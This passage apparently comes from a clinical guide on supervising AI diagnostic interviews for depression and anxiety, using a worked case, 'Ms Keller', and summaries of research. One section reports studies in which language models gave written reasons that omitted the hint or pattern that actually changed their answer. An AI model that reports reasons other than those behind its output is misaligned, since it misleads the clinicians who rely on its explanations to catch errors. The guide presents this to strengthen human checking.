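A negative screen should therefore never close a case, cancel an appointment or replace the clinician's own question. Ms Keller gave her answer of "not at all" to a machine on one evening, and it covered only the previous two weeks. Her clinician should ask her again in conversation at the appointment, and the service should repeat the question at later symptom checks. Every patient should receive crisis contacts, whatever they answer.

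### How many alerts a service should expect

In this hypothetical example, 20 of every 1,000 new patients need help the same day, in the judgement of a clinician who speaks to them. Each correct alert takes an hour of clinician time, including any calls to relatives or emergency services, and each false alert takes 20 minutes.

| When the program sends an alert | Urgent patients found | Urgent patients missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Clinician hours |
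|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when follow-up answers suggest intent or a plan | 14 (70%) | 6 | 49 (5% of the other 980) | 22% | 30 |
| Any item 9 answer above "not at all" | 16 (80%) | 4 | 147 (15%) | 10% | 65 |
| Any such answer, or worrying free text | 18 (90%) | 2 | 245 (25%) | 7% | 100 |

With each step down the table, clinicians find two more patients in danger and spend about 35 more hours. The extra time is reasonable, especially as many of the false alerts would concern patients who think about death and need a careful assessment, though not that day. Patients' answers to the follow-up questions about intent and plans should determine how quickly the clinician calls, not whether they call. Even the broadest rule produces no alert for 737 patients, two of whom are in danger.

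The total hours understate the staffing problem because alerts are not evenly spaced. If the 1,000 interviews took place over four weeks with 160 staffed hours, the broadest rule would keep one clinician busy about 62% of that time. If alerts arrived at random, about six in ten would come in while the clinician was still handling an earlier one. Meeting a 15-minute deadline would be impossible without a second clinician or a way to handle the most urgent alerts first.

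Keeping the AI interview open around the clock would raise the hours of cover from 160 to 672 over the same four weeks, even if few alerts came in at night. A service can share that cover with a crisis team that has agreed to take its alerts. Without such an agreement, it should close the interview outside staffed hours and show crisis contacts instead, even though this makes the AI interviewer much less convenient.

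## Checking patients' answers against clinical expertise

Most patients who complete an AI interview will not trigger an alert. The clinician's main task with them is to decide whether their answers meet the diagnostic criteria. For example, "I sleep badly" counts towards a major depressive episode only if the poor sleep occurs nearly every day, has lasted at least two weeks alongside the other symptoms, and has no better explanation, such as a newborn baby.

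### From an answer to a criterion

Each criterion raises up to five questions. The table applies them to some of what Ms Keller told the AI at home.

| Question | What the clinician has to establish | What Ms Keller reported | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | The complaint is the one the criterion describes | She cannot concentrate at work | Present |
| Frequency | Nearly every day for depression, more days than not for worry | Poor concentration on "more than half the days" | Unclear |
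| Duration | Two weeks for depression, six months for worry | Low mood and worry for about seven months | Present |
| Impairment | Significant distress, or real difficulty at work, at home or with other people | She is "still managing" at work | Unclear |
| Exclusion: past mania or hypomania | No such episode, ever | She has never had a manic episode | Denied |
| Exclusion: medical cause | No illness or substance explains the symptoms | Nothing, because the AI did not ask about thyroid disease | Not asked |

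"Denied" should mean that the patient understood a question about the symptom and said no. Ms Keller's denial of mania barely meets that standard, because she was asked about a technical term. "Unclear" covers vague answers, contradictory answers and refusals, and the clinician should note when the patient refused to answer.

Software that turns a conversation into a score can easily lose the difference between "denied" and "not asked". *EDA* (2026), a research system that looks for signs of depression, separates supporting statements, explicit denials and uncertainties, and does not count an unmentioned symptom as evidence against depression. It also disregards other people's experiences, problems that have resolved, and medication taken for an unstated purpose.

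Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 language models fill in an eight-question version of the PHQ-9 from 189 recorded interviews, using 880 combinations of model, instructions and scoring method. Telling the models to rate undiscussed symptoms as absent lowered the median share of people flagged by 27 percentage points.

The marks also show whether the patient has the five symptoms needed for a depressive episode. If *p* of the nine symptoms are present and *u* are unclear or not asked, the patient meets the count when *p* is at least 5 and cannot meet it when *p* + *u* is below 5. Otherwise, the clinician has to ask more questions.

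Suppose Ms Keller scores 16 on the PHQ-9, with 3 points each for low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep and tiredness, 2 for concentration, and 1 each for appetite and worthlessness. Her total is well above the usual cut-off of 10, but she has only four symptoms nearly every day. Appetite and worthlessness trouble her on "several days", which is too seldom to count. Concentration is the possible fifth symptom, so her answer to one follow-up question determines whether she has the five symptoms required.

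### What a questionnaire score can settle

The PHQ-9's nine questions correspond to DSM-5's nine symptoms of depression, but the total score does not show which symptoms produced it. A patient can score 10 by reporting poor sleep, tiredness, poor appetite, poor concentration and restlessness on more than half the days. Without low mood or loss of interest, that patient cannot meet the DSM-5 criteria for depression. The questions also cover how many days each symptom occurred but not how long it lasted each day, and they do not cover causes or past episodes.

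The GAD-7 matches its diagnosis less closely. Its developers started with 13 questions and kept the seven that correlated best with the total, according to *Psychometric Properties of the General Anxiety Disorder 7-Item (GAD-7) Scale*. Those seven cover nervousness, uncontrollable worry, excessive worry, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and fear that something awful might happen. They leave out poor sleep, tiredness and poor concentration, the three associated symptoms that Ms Keller reported. Her score of 14 is evidence of worry, but not of those symptoms or the six-month duration.

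Even so, both questionnaires are useful for screening. A meta-analysis by Negeri and colleagues pooled data from 44,503 participants. At a cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 had a sensitivity of 85% (95% confidence interval 79% to 89%) and a specificity of 85% (82% to 87%) against semi-structured interviews, mostly the SCID, as *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports. *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* gives the GAD-7 a pooled sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 84% for generalised anxiety disorder at a cut-off of 8.

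*Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* reports that the PHQ-9's sensitivity was only 67% to 75% against fully structured interviews. In these interviews, the interviewer reads a script word for word, whereas a semi-structured interview allows extra questions and clinical judgement, as Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018) explain in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*. Scripted interviews may therefore diagnose some people whom a clinician would rule out after one more question. An AI that reads out fixed questions has the same weakness, even if it sounds fluent.

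In the family practice from the first section, 10% of patients were depressed. At 85% sensitivity and specificity, only about 39% of the patients the PHQ-9 flagged there were depressed. The table gives the full count for 1,000 patients, including the depressed patients the PHQ-9 misses.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| PHQ-9 score below 10 | 15 | 765 | 780 |
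| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Across the pooled confidence intervals, the positive predictive value would range from roughly 33% to 43%. A clinician who approved a depression diagnosis for everyone above the cut-off would therefore be wrong more often than right. The clinician has to find out what the questionnaire left out. Having the AI repeat the nine questions in conversation would probably help little, because patients would tend to give the same answers for the same reasons.

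Predictive value can be even lower for anxiety. In *The Psychometric Properties and Clinical Utility of the Korean Version of GAD-7*, a cut-off of 8 gave a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 85%, but only 31% of the people it flagged had generalised anxiety disorder. In *Assessing anxiety among adolescents in Hong Kong*, where few of the adolescents had the disorder, the figure was 7.1% at a cut-off of 10.

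A high GAD-7 score is also weak evidence of a separate anxiety disorder in someone who is depressed. *Comparative Efficacy of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder 7-Item Scale* covers 240 pregnant and postpartum women, 45% of whom had major depression as their main diagnosis. With a cut-off of 10, the GAD-7 correctly ruled out generalised anxiety disorder in only 51.5% of the women who didn't have it. Ms Keller's clinician should expect her GAD-7 score to be high whether or not she has two disorders.

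Physical illness creates a similar problem because it can cause tiredness, poor sleep and changes in appetite. *Diagnostic accuracy of depression questionnaires in adult patients with diabetes* pooled studies that scored the PHQ-9 in two ways. The simple cut-off of 10 had a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 79.7%. A stricter method, which copies the diagnostic rule by requiring five symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest, had a sensitivity of 60.9% and a specificity of 64.0%. The confidence intervals were wide, but the result does not suggest that software can reproduce a diagnosis by applying the rule to questionnaire answers.

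### How clinicians and models judge the same interview

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of people and AI at this task. It uses the Association for Methodology and Documentation in Psychiatry (AMDP) system, a list of 100 psychiatric signs and symptoms that is widely used by clinicians in German-speaking countries. Raters marked each item as absent, present or not assessable from the interview.

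Psychiatrists trained in the AMDP system interviewed one actor playing three patients, one with depression, one with mania and one with schizophrenia. The actor was briefed for about an hour on each role and improvised the answers. Three senior psychiatrists who teach the system then spent about three hours per interview agreeing on the reference ratings. A group of 108 clinicians from three German hospitals, 71% of them physicians still in specialist training, watched videos of the interviews. Most rated one interview and had 15 minutes after it ended to finish. Ten language models read only the transcripts.

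GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview were the most accurate models, at 72% each. The researchers used GPT-5.1 for the detailed comparison.

| Interview | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 81% | 79% (36% to 89%) |
| Mania | 76% | 68% (37% to 83%) |
| Schizophrenia | 60% | 58% (36% to 79%) |
| All three | 72% | 68% (36% to 89%) |

None of the differences in the three interviews was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Lenz and colleagues also chose the best of ten models on the same interviews they used for the comparison, which biases the result in that model's favor. Giving the models the AMDP definitions raised the top two from 70% to 72% but lowered the average of all ten from 63% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 84% to 68% on the depression interview. A clinic therefore cannot assume that including the diagnostic manual in an AI's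 instructions will improve its symptom ratings.

The errors are more useful to a supervisor than the averages. The next table shows the number of errors across all three interviews, based on the clinicians' most common rating for each item.

| Experts' rating | Wrong rating | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | 9 | 14 |
| Absent | Not assessable | 28 | 3 |
| Present | Absent | 5 | 6 |
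| Present | Not assessable | 9 | 2 |
| Not assessable | Absent | 23 | 28 |
| Not assessable | Present | 10 | 16 |
| Total errors | | 84 | 69 |

Clinicians tended to infer too much. In 44 of their 69 errors, they marked a symptom as present or absent when the experts thought the interview left it unclear. GPT-5.1 rated items "not assessable" more often, particularly the nine that depend on observation, such as blunted affect and restless movement. It gave those items this rating in 17 of 27 cases, which is reasonable because it did not have the video, whereas the clinicians' most common rating was never "not assessable". But it also gave this rating more often on the other items, at 19.4% compared with the clinicians' 11.4%.

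Despite this caution, GPT-5.1 gave a definite answer on 33 items that the experts considered unsettled, and 23 of those answers were "absent". An unfounded "absent" is more dangerous than an unnecessary "not assessable" because it can end the inquiry, while the latter only adds one question for the clinician. If an AI marks past hypomania as absent in Ms Keller's case, the clinician should look for the question that produced the mark.

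Three acted interviews cannot show how accurate either group would be with real patients. The Central Institute of Mental Health's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI’s Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* stresses that the 72% and 68% refer to individual symptoms rather than diagnoses. Most of the clinicians were inexperienced, so the comparison provides little evidence of how specialists would perform.

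### When two readers disagree

Lenz and colleagues also simulated ways to settle disagreements between clinicians. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same interview. The two clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. For these, they compared three ways of choosing the final rating: picking one of the two ratings at random, using a board-certified clinician's rating, or using GPT-5.1's rating.

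| Share of disputed items rated correctly | Random choice | Board-certified clinician | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 63% | 69% |
| Mania | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Schizophrenia | 41% | 59% | 52% |

Choosing at random between two different ratings is a weak baseline, because at most one can be right and the choice therefore succeeds at most half the time. The comparison with specialists used nine board-certified clinicians for depression, eight for mania and three for schizophrenia. No pair of clinicians discussed a disagreement or asked the patient anything, and the simulation left mistakes uncorrected when both clinicians made them.

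The results support a limited use of second reading. An AI can help settle a dispute over what a transcript contains, at least in an interview about depression. It should not decide whether a patient has a symptom that nobody explored, such as Ms Keller's hypomania, because only she can supply the answer.

The choice of AI could also change the screening result. Lin selected model configurations that ranked people reasonably well, meaning that at least 70% of the time they scored someone who had screened positive for depression above someone who had not. On average, two of these configurations drawn at random reached opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", shifted the flagged share of participants by a median of 21 percentage points.

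For example, two models put people in roughly the right order with almost equal accuracy, but one gave nearly everyone higher scores. Among 100 people, 30 of whom had screened positive on their own questionnaires, the higher-scoring model would flag 80 and miss one of the 30, while the other would flag 24 and miss 14.

Resetting the cut-offs with questionnaire results from 40 participants raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement to 20%. Even when Lin made the models flag equal numbers of people, they disagreed about 18% of participants. Lin tested fairly small open models that gave scores without written reasoning, and compared them with self-reports rather than diagnoses. Larger models may be more consistent, but until a clinic has evidence that its own system is more consistent, it should treat a change of model or instructions as a change of second reader and record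 which version produced each reading.

### Good totals can hide wrong answers

Severity scales provide another check on whether AI interprets symptoms correctly. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o on the 21-item Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Three senior psychiatric nurses wrote ten cases and took turns acting as patient and evaluator. ChatGPT scored each transcript three times, and the researchers averaged its scores.

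Agreement with the scripted scores, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 means identical scores), was 0.974 for ChatGPT's totals and 0.992 for the nurses'. The nurses agreed perfectly with the scripts on 11 of the 21 individual items, and ChatGPT on two. ChatGPT scored weight loss as 0 for every patient, including those whose scripts called for more. It may have scored a symptom as absent when the patient did not clearly describe it. It sometimes gave 3 points on insomnia and physical-symptom items that allow no more than 2, and it added up the total wrongly in 10 of the 30 scoring sessions.

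Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total, and an intraclass correlation is also higher when the cases range from almost no symptoms to severe depression, as these did. The nurses also had an advantage because the same three people wrote the scripts, played the patients and did the human scoring. The model dates from 2024, so newer ones may add correctly. A clinic can avoid addition errors by having ordinary software calculate the total, but it still needs a clinician to check the items.

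Vail and colleagues tested ADAPTS, the commercial system that assigns each Hamilton item to a separate agent, on recordings of 204 real interviews, 121 with patients at eating disorder services and 83 from a depression study. Each agent must find the relevant passages and write a justification before it scores its item. The developers excluded physical slowing, agitation and anxious behaviour during the interview because a transcript cannot show them.

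The system ranked patients by severity much as the human raters did with all five language models tested, but its scores were often inaccurate. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average error on the depression scale was 2.2 points among the eating disorder patients, most of whom had mild depressive symptoms, and 4.9 points in the depression study. Every model overestimated insomnia and anxiety on that scale. Scores on its two anxiety items correlated with human scores at only 0.2 to 0.4, although most models did well on the separate anxiety scale. Scores for suicidal thoughts were much closer to the human ratings.

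The developers also gave the agents rules like those experienced raters use, such as ignoring insomnia with an obvious outside cause. Average error fell with two models and rose with the other three. The paper's abstract reports absolute agreement of 0.877 with these rules, but the detailed results list that value as a correlation, and the highest absolute agreement for the two sets of recordings combined is 0.844.

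Both studies found that AI overrates insomnia, so a clinician should ask again about sleep whenever it affects the diagnosis. For Ms Keller, the useful details are how long she lies awake, how often, and whether noise, shift work or caffeine explains it.

### Patients who are still coping

DSM-5 requires significant distress or impairment, so a patient can function well at work and still have depression or an anxiety disorder. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) report that AI may give good functioning too much weight. They gave five language models transcripts of interviews with 555 adults who had also completed the SCID. The interviews covered stressful events, coping and support, but did not ask directly about symptoms.

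GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy, at 86% for depression and 72% for anxiety disorders. A program that always answered "no" would have done about as well, scoring about 85% and 73%, because only 14.6% of participants had depression and 27.0% had an anxiety disorder.

The researchers then counted words about symptoms, impairment and coping in GPT-4.1 Mini's written explanations. The explanations contained more words about symptoms, coping, support and good functioning when the model missed an anxiety disorder than when it detected one. When it missed depression, they contained fewer words about impairment. The word counts predicted the model's answers better than they predicted the SCID diagnoses, which suggests the model gave impairment and coping more weight than the diagnoses justified.

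Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model often identified symptoms but discounted them when the person seemed to be managing. However, the word count behind this conclusion may include symptoms that the model mentioned only to say they were absent. The paper's sample explanation, for example, lists low mood and hopelessness among problems the participant had not clearly reported. Written explanations may also fail to reflect how a model reached its answer.

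The pattern is still worth checking for, because clinicians can make the same mistake. Ms Keller's remark that she is "still managing" could lead either the AI or the clinician to mark impairment as absent. The clinician should ask what she does or gives up to manage. She may be working late every evening to keep up, or she may have stopped seeing her friends to save her energy for work.

### Language, culture and under-reporting

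A cut-off that works in one population may miss many patients in another. In *Validity of the Spanish-Language Patient Health Questionnaires 2 and 9*, the best PHQ-9 cut-off ranged from 5 to 12 across studies. In *Validity of the Chinese Language Patient Health Questionnaire 2 and 9*, it ranged from 6 to 11, and 10 was the most common. In *The reliability and diagnostic accuracy of the GAD-7 and GAD-2*, which covered 1,467 people in Latvian primary care, the most balanced GAD-7 cut-off for generalised anxiety disorder was only 5. At that cut-off, the GAD-7 had a sensitivity of 79.8% and a specificity of 70.0% against the MINI. It was worse at detecting social phobia and agoraphobia, so clinicians should still ask about anxiety when the score is low.

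Culture may explain some of these differences, but so may the different translations, clinics and reference interviews the studies used. Researchers who pick the best cut-off after seeing the results will also get a somewhat different one each time. Clinics should look for a study done in their patients' language and in a similar setting before adopting a cut-off.

*The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* reports that a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 identified 68.6% of the primary care patients in Botswana whom the MINI classed as depressed. Some of the patients it missed may have played down their symptoms, and others may describe distress in terms the questionnaire does not use. The MINI may also have wrongly classed some of them as depressed. The accuracy figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

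Lowering the cut-off identifies more patients with depression but also wrongly flags many more without it. Based on the Botswana figures, if 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed, a cut-off of 10 identifies 69 of them and wrongly flags 184 others, while a cut-off of 5 identifies 93 and wrongly flags 480. Asking better questions is a more practical way to address under-reporting than using a very low cut-off. A patient who denies feeling depressed may readily talk about headaches, exhaustion or no longer going to church, and the clinician can start from there. Patients who expect an employer or relative to see their answers may say more once they know who will read them.

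Language models may introduce further differences between groups of patients. All five models in the Zhu study were more accurate about depression in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, was 91% accurate for men and 82% for women. Accuracy depends partly on how common a disorder is in each group, so this gap alone does not prove bias. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy for anxiety disorders was 69% among White participants and 56% among others, whereas GPT-4.1 Mini's was 71% in both groups. In Lin's study, 14% of the configurations produced a statistically significant difference in depression scores between men and women that did not appear in participants' own questionnaires.

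A clinician should not guess how a patient's background affects their answers, or assume that the AI has adjusted for it correctly. If the patient answered in a second language, the clinician should repeat the important questions in the patient's preferred language, with a professional interpreter if necessary. A partner or friend can sometimes describe changes the patient has not noticed, but the clinician should speak to them only if the patient agrees.

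### A checking procedure

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole. It targets the errors described above and requires a clinician who can speak to the patient.

1. Mark the criteria from the transcript before opening the AI's draft. Beside each mark, note the answer that supports it. If no answer supports it, change the mark to "not asked".
2. Re-ask any answer that could change the diagnosis. This includes low mood and loss of interest when either is in doubt, any symptom that would bring the count to five or take it below five, and the duration of worry when it is close to six months. Always ask again about past high energy, medical causes, alcohol and drugs, and suicidal thoughts, even if the transcript contains a clear "no".
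3. Ask for a recent example instead of repeating the AI's wording. "What was your concentration like yesterday?" gives the clinician more to judge than another choice between "several days" and "more than half the days".
4. Observe what the transcript cannot show, including the patient's movement, speech and expression. If the clinician has only telephoned, the visual signs remain "not assessable".
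5. Interview afresh if the answers contradict one another, the patient misunderstood several questions, someone else may have supplied the answers, or the clinician and the AI disagree about a core symptom or an exclusion. The clinician should begin with an open question and keep the AI's summary out of sight. The SCID or the MINI is a good choice when the diagnosis remains uncertain.
6. Record disagreements without overwriting them. The record should show the AI's mark, the clinician's first mark, what the patient said when asked again, and the final mark with a reason. A criterion can remain "unclear" if the record says who will return to it and when.

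At Ms Keller's appointment, the clinician's first marks, based on the transcript, match the AI's except on past hypomania. The clinician marks this "unclear" because the AI asked only about a "manic episode".

| Criterion | AI's mark | What the clinician learns | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor concentration nearly every day | Unclear | She lost track of simple tasks on six of the past seven days, including the weekend | Present |
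| Distress or impairment | Unclear | She works late most evenings to keep up and has stopped seeing friends | Present |
| Past hypomania | Denied | Asked about needing little sleep while full of energy, she describes the week when she was 27 | Present |
| Medical cause | Not asked | She knows of no illness and takes no medication; the clinician orders a thyroid test | Unclear until the result arrives |
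| Worry not better explained by another disorder | Unclear | Her worry and low mood began in the same month, and she cannot say which came first | Unclear |

The first two answers confirm a depressive episode with significant impairment. The third changes the diagnosis because her good week lasted longer than the four-day minimum for hypomania and brought at least three of its symptoms, and her friends could see the change. The clinician records bipolar II disorder as the provisional diagnosis, subject to the thyroid result, and plans to reconsider generalised anxiety disorder once her mood has improved.

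If the AI records mania as "denied" and the clinician records it as "present", both entries stay in the record, with a note that they differ because the AI asked about mania by name. The clinic can then replace that question with one about sleep and energy before the next patient's interview.

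## Explaining the AI's conclusion so that clinicians catch its errors

After marking the criteria from the transcript, the clinician opens the AI's draft. If the draft disagrees with the clinician's marks, the AI's explanation should help the clinician quickly find out which is wrong. It should give statements that the clinician can check against the transcript or ask the patient about, not just well-written reasons.

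### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose the AI drafts a diagnosis of major depressive disorder before Ms Keller's appointment. It could support that diagnosis in any of these ways.

| Explanation | What the clinician sees | What the clinician can verify | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations linked to criteria | Her words about sleep beside the sleep criterion | That she wrote them, what the question was, and whether they meet the criterion | Topics that the interview never covered |
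| Report of supporting, conflicting and missing evidence | Points for and against each disorder, with thyroid disease marked "not asked" | Each point against the transcript | Gaps that the program overlooked |
| Decision tree | The yes-or-no answers that led to depression | Each answer, and the rule that followed from it | Disorders and questions outside the tree |
| Feature weights | "Poor sleep: +15 points" | Whether the program recorded her sleep correctly | Whether poor sleep deserves that weight, and anything the model did not receive as input |

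Quotations are the easiest to check because ordinary software can confirm that each one appears word for word in the transcript. The clinician still has to judge what it means. But the AI can put an accurate quotation under the wrong heading. *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification* (Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani, 2026) describes a model that sorts phrases from online posts into categories related to depression. The first version often filed social withdrawal under "lifestyle" instead of "symptoms". A clinician who read only its list of symptoms could have missed that a patient had stopped seeing friends. Six mental health practitioners reviewed that version, and their comments led to a second one with ten categories instead of five.

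PsyCIDRA's report puts the evidence in a fixed order. It first states whether the interview gathered enough information and summarises the problem. It then lists the findings, each with its timing and its relevance to the diagnosis, followed by other possible explanations and a ranked list of disorders. A separate safety assessment comes before the final hypotheses.

In Mohammadi and colleagues' published example, a simulated patient has had checking and washing rituals for more than seven years. The report ranks obsessive-compulsive disorder first. It lists brain injury as a less likely cause because the rituals began before the patient's accident. However, it notes that the interview never covered substance use and that nobody had confirmed or excluded a head injury, so its final confidence is only "moderate". A supervisor can then ask the patient about both points.

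The format has weaknesses. The example only summarizes its findings, and the study's reports were in English although the interviews were in Persian. A clinician could not search such a transcript for the report's wording, so each finding should include a quotation in the patient's own language. The program also lists the gaps itself, so if it misses hypomania when interpreting the interview, it may miss the symptom again when listing what is missing. This is a good reason to check every report against the clinic's fixed list of required topics.

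The best-known method for calculating feature weights is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It divides a model's prediction among its inputs. For each input *i*, the software calculates *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*), where *S* is a set of other inputs and *v* is the model's prediction from a given set. The input's weight is the average of this difference over every order in which the inputs could be added.

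A hypothetical model with two inputs estimates the probability of depression at 20% with no information about the patient, 50% given only the PHQ-9 score, 30% given only that the patient sleeps badly, and 70% given both. The PHQ-9 score adds 30 percentage points if it is included first and 40 if it is included second, so its weight is the average, 35. Poor sleep adds 10 points if first and 20 if second, so its weight is 15. The two weights add up to the 50-point rise from 20% to 70%.

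The clinician can check whether the program recorded Ms Keller's sleep correctly, but can't check the figure of 15 against the transcript because it describes the model. If the model has no input for past hypomania, the feature weights won't include it. Feature weights can help developers discover that a model relies on something irrelevant, but they give a supervising clinician little to ask the patient about.

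PsyCIDRA's layout with a quotation beside each finding is probably the most useful format for a first diagnosis. It also comes closest to meeting the FDA's condition that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

### Decision trees and overdiagnosis

A decision tree can change the diagnosis as well as explain it. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, tested this on written cases from *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a casebook for the current revision of DSM-5, using trees from a companion handbook on telling disorders apart. They used some of the 93 cases to refine the instructions and the rest to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o (Dolan, 2026, *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*). In one method, they gave the model a case and asked for likely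 diagnoses. In the other, the model answered a series of yes-or-no questions, and its answers determined the path through the tree.

| GPT-4o | Asked directly | With decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76.7% | 70.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 40.4% | 65.3% |

For every 100 diagnoses it should have made, GPT-4o found about 77 when asked directly but also proposed about 113 wrong ones. With the trees, it found about 71, and the number of wrong ones fell by two-thirds, to about 38. GPT-4o's loss of sensitivity was not statistically significant, but sensitivity fell significantly in four of the study's six experiments.

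Fewer false diagnoses would make someone like Ms Keller less likely to receive three labels for one set of symptoms. But a missed diagnosis is harder for a supervisor to notice, because the draft contains nothing to question. A clinic that uses a tree should let the clinician see which branches the program closed and which answer led it to close each one.

The wording of the questions mattered too. While refining the trees, the researchers found that the models confused substance use with the side effects of medical treatment and misread "ego-dystonic", a term for thoughts that feel foreign to the person having them. Clinicians should therefore test the individual questions as well as the logic that connects them.

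Sarma told Dolan that diagnosis from written cases is much easier than diagnosis in practice, and that he expected the models to do much worse with real patients. The published cases may also have been in the models' training data. The study measured the models' accuracy and did not test whether a tree helps clinicians catch mistakes.

### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. With a decision tree, the path determines the diagnosis, although why the model answered "yes" or "no" at each step may remain unclear. A language model's written reasons are not guaranteed to be faithful. The model generates them as it generates any other text, and they can be convincing without describing the process that led to its conclusion.

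Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model trained to write out its reasoning. When the hint changed its answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Both studies used models that are now old, but no later result justifies assuming that a psychiatric product is free of the problem.

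This could matter in a clinic. In Lin's study of depression ratings, reversing the answer letters changed how many people the models flagged, but no clinical rationale would list the order of the letters as a reason for diagnosing depression.

The program PsyCIDRA writes out the evidence before it names a disorder, so that the diagnosis can build on that text. This may improve the reasoning, but Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that such reports "do not establish faithful explanations". The model might favour a diagnosis from the start and select evidence to fit it.

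The clinician can still check a quotation in that case, because it is only a claim about the transcript. If Ms Keller did write that she sleeps badly nearly every day, the clinician can count the symptom, however the AI reached its conclusion. The AI's reasons are best used to find the relevant evidence in the transcript.

Even so, a program can support a wrong diagnosis with genuine quotations. Every quotation about Ms Keller's low mood, lost interest, sleep and tiredness could be accurate even though she has bipolar II disorder. The clinician also has to ask what evidence would count against the diagnosis and whether anybody looked for it.

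### SimClinician: an interface without clinicians

Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, present a more elaborate interface for psychologists assessing depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. It combines several kinds of evidence:

- questionnaire scores with their cut-offs;
- a picture of the patient's speech that marks flat tone, long silences and bursts of stress, with thresholds the psychologist can adjust;
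- a timeline of wording, such as negative or absolute statements, with quotations that the psychologist can filter by category;
- an animated face that reproduces the patient's smiles, frowns, blinks and gaze without revealing their identity;
- a final screen with a risk gauge and buttons to confirm the AI's severity rating, raise it, lower it or defer the decision.

The quotations and the animated face could help someone review an interview afterward, especially since many patients would not want a clinic to circulate video of them.

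Cenacchi and colleagues used 276 recorded interviews to simulate 480,000 decisions under 48 combinations of conditions. No psychologist took part, and the "synthetic psychologists" were rules with some random variation. Requiring an extra confirmation before an override raised acceptance of the AI's rating by 22.9 percentage points, which the researchers present as a gain in reliability.

That result is weak evidence of how psychologists would behave. In the published algorithm, the extra step turns an override into an acceptance whenever the simulated psychologist's probability of overriding falls below a set threshold, so a rise in acceptance was built in. The rule for choosing between confirming and overriding also does not use the quotations, speech or facial movements, so the simulation could not show whether seeing that evidence improves a decision.

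Higher acceptance is good only when the AI is right. A confirmation step that applies to overrides makes correcting the AI more work than agreeing with it, but a clinic that wants to catch errors should make disagreeing at least as easy. Cenacchi and colleagues themselves recommend pilot tests with clinicians and warn against mistaking gains in simulation for clinical benefit.

### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong answers?

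The mental health experiment closest to this question studied treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for written cases of depression, sometimes with a model's recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve clinicians' agreement with a panel of expert psychopharmacologists. When a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians made significantly worse choices than they did without the model. The study predates current language models.

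In a 2023 study in hospital medicine, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When they also saw images highlighting what had influenced the model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly better. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark study of AI second opinions, cites this result alongside work by Umerenkov and colleagues, in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a suggested diagnosis even though they contained errors.

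Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases. All of them could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second about 14 percentage points less, according to Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx*. The second group was also 18.3 percentage points less accurate in its first-choice diagnosis. Since both groups had access to ChatGPT, the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with working alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI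 advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

The format of the explanation can matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from images and a short description.

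| GPT-4's output | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Radiologists who followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
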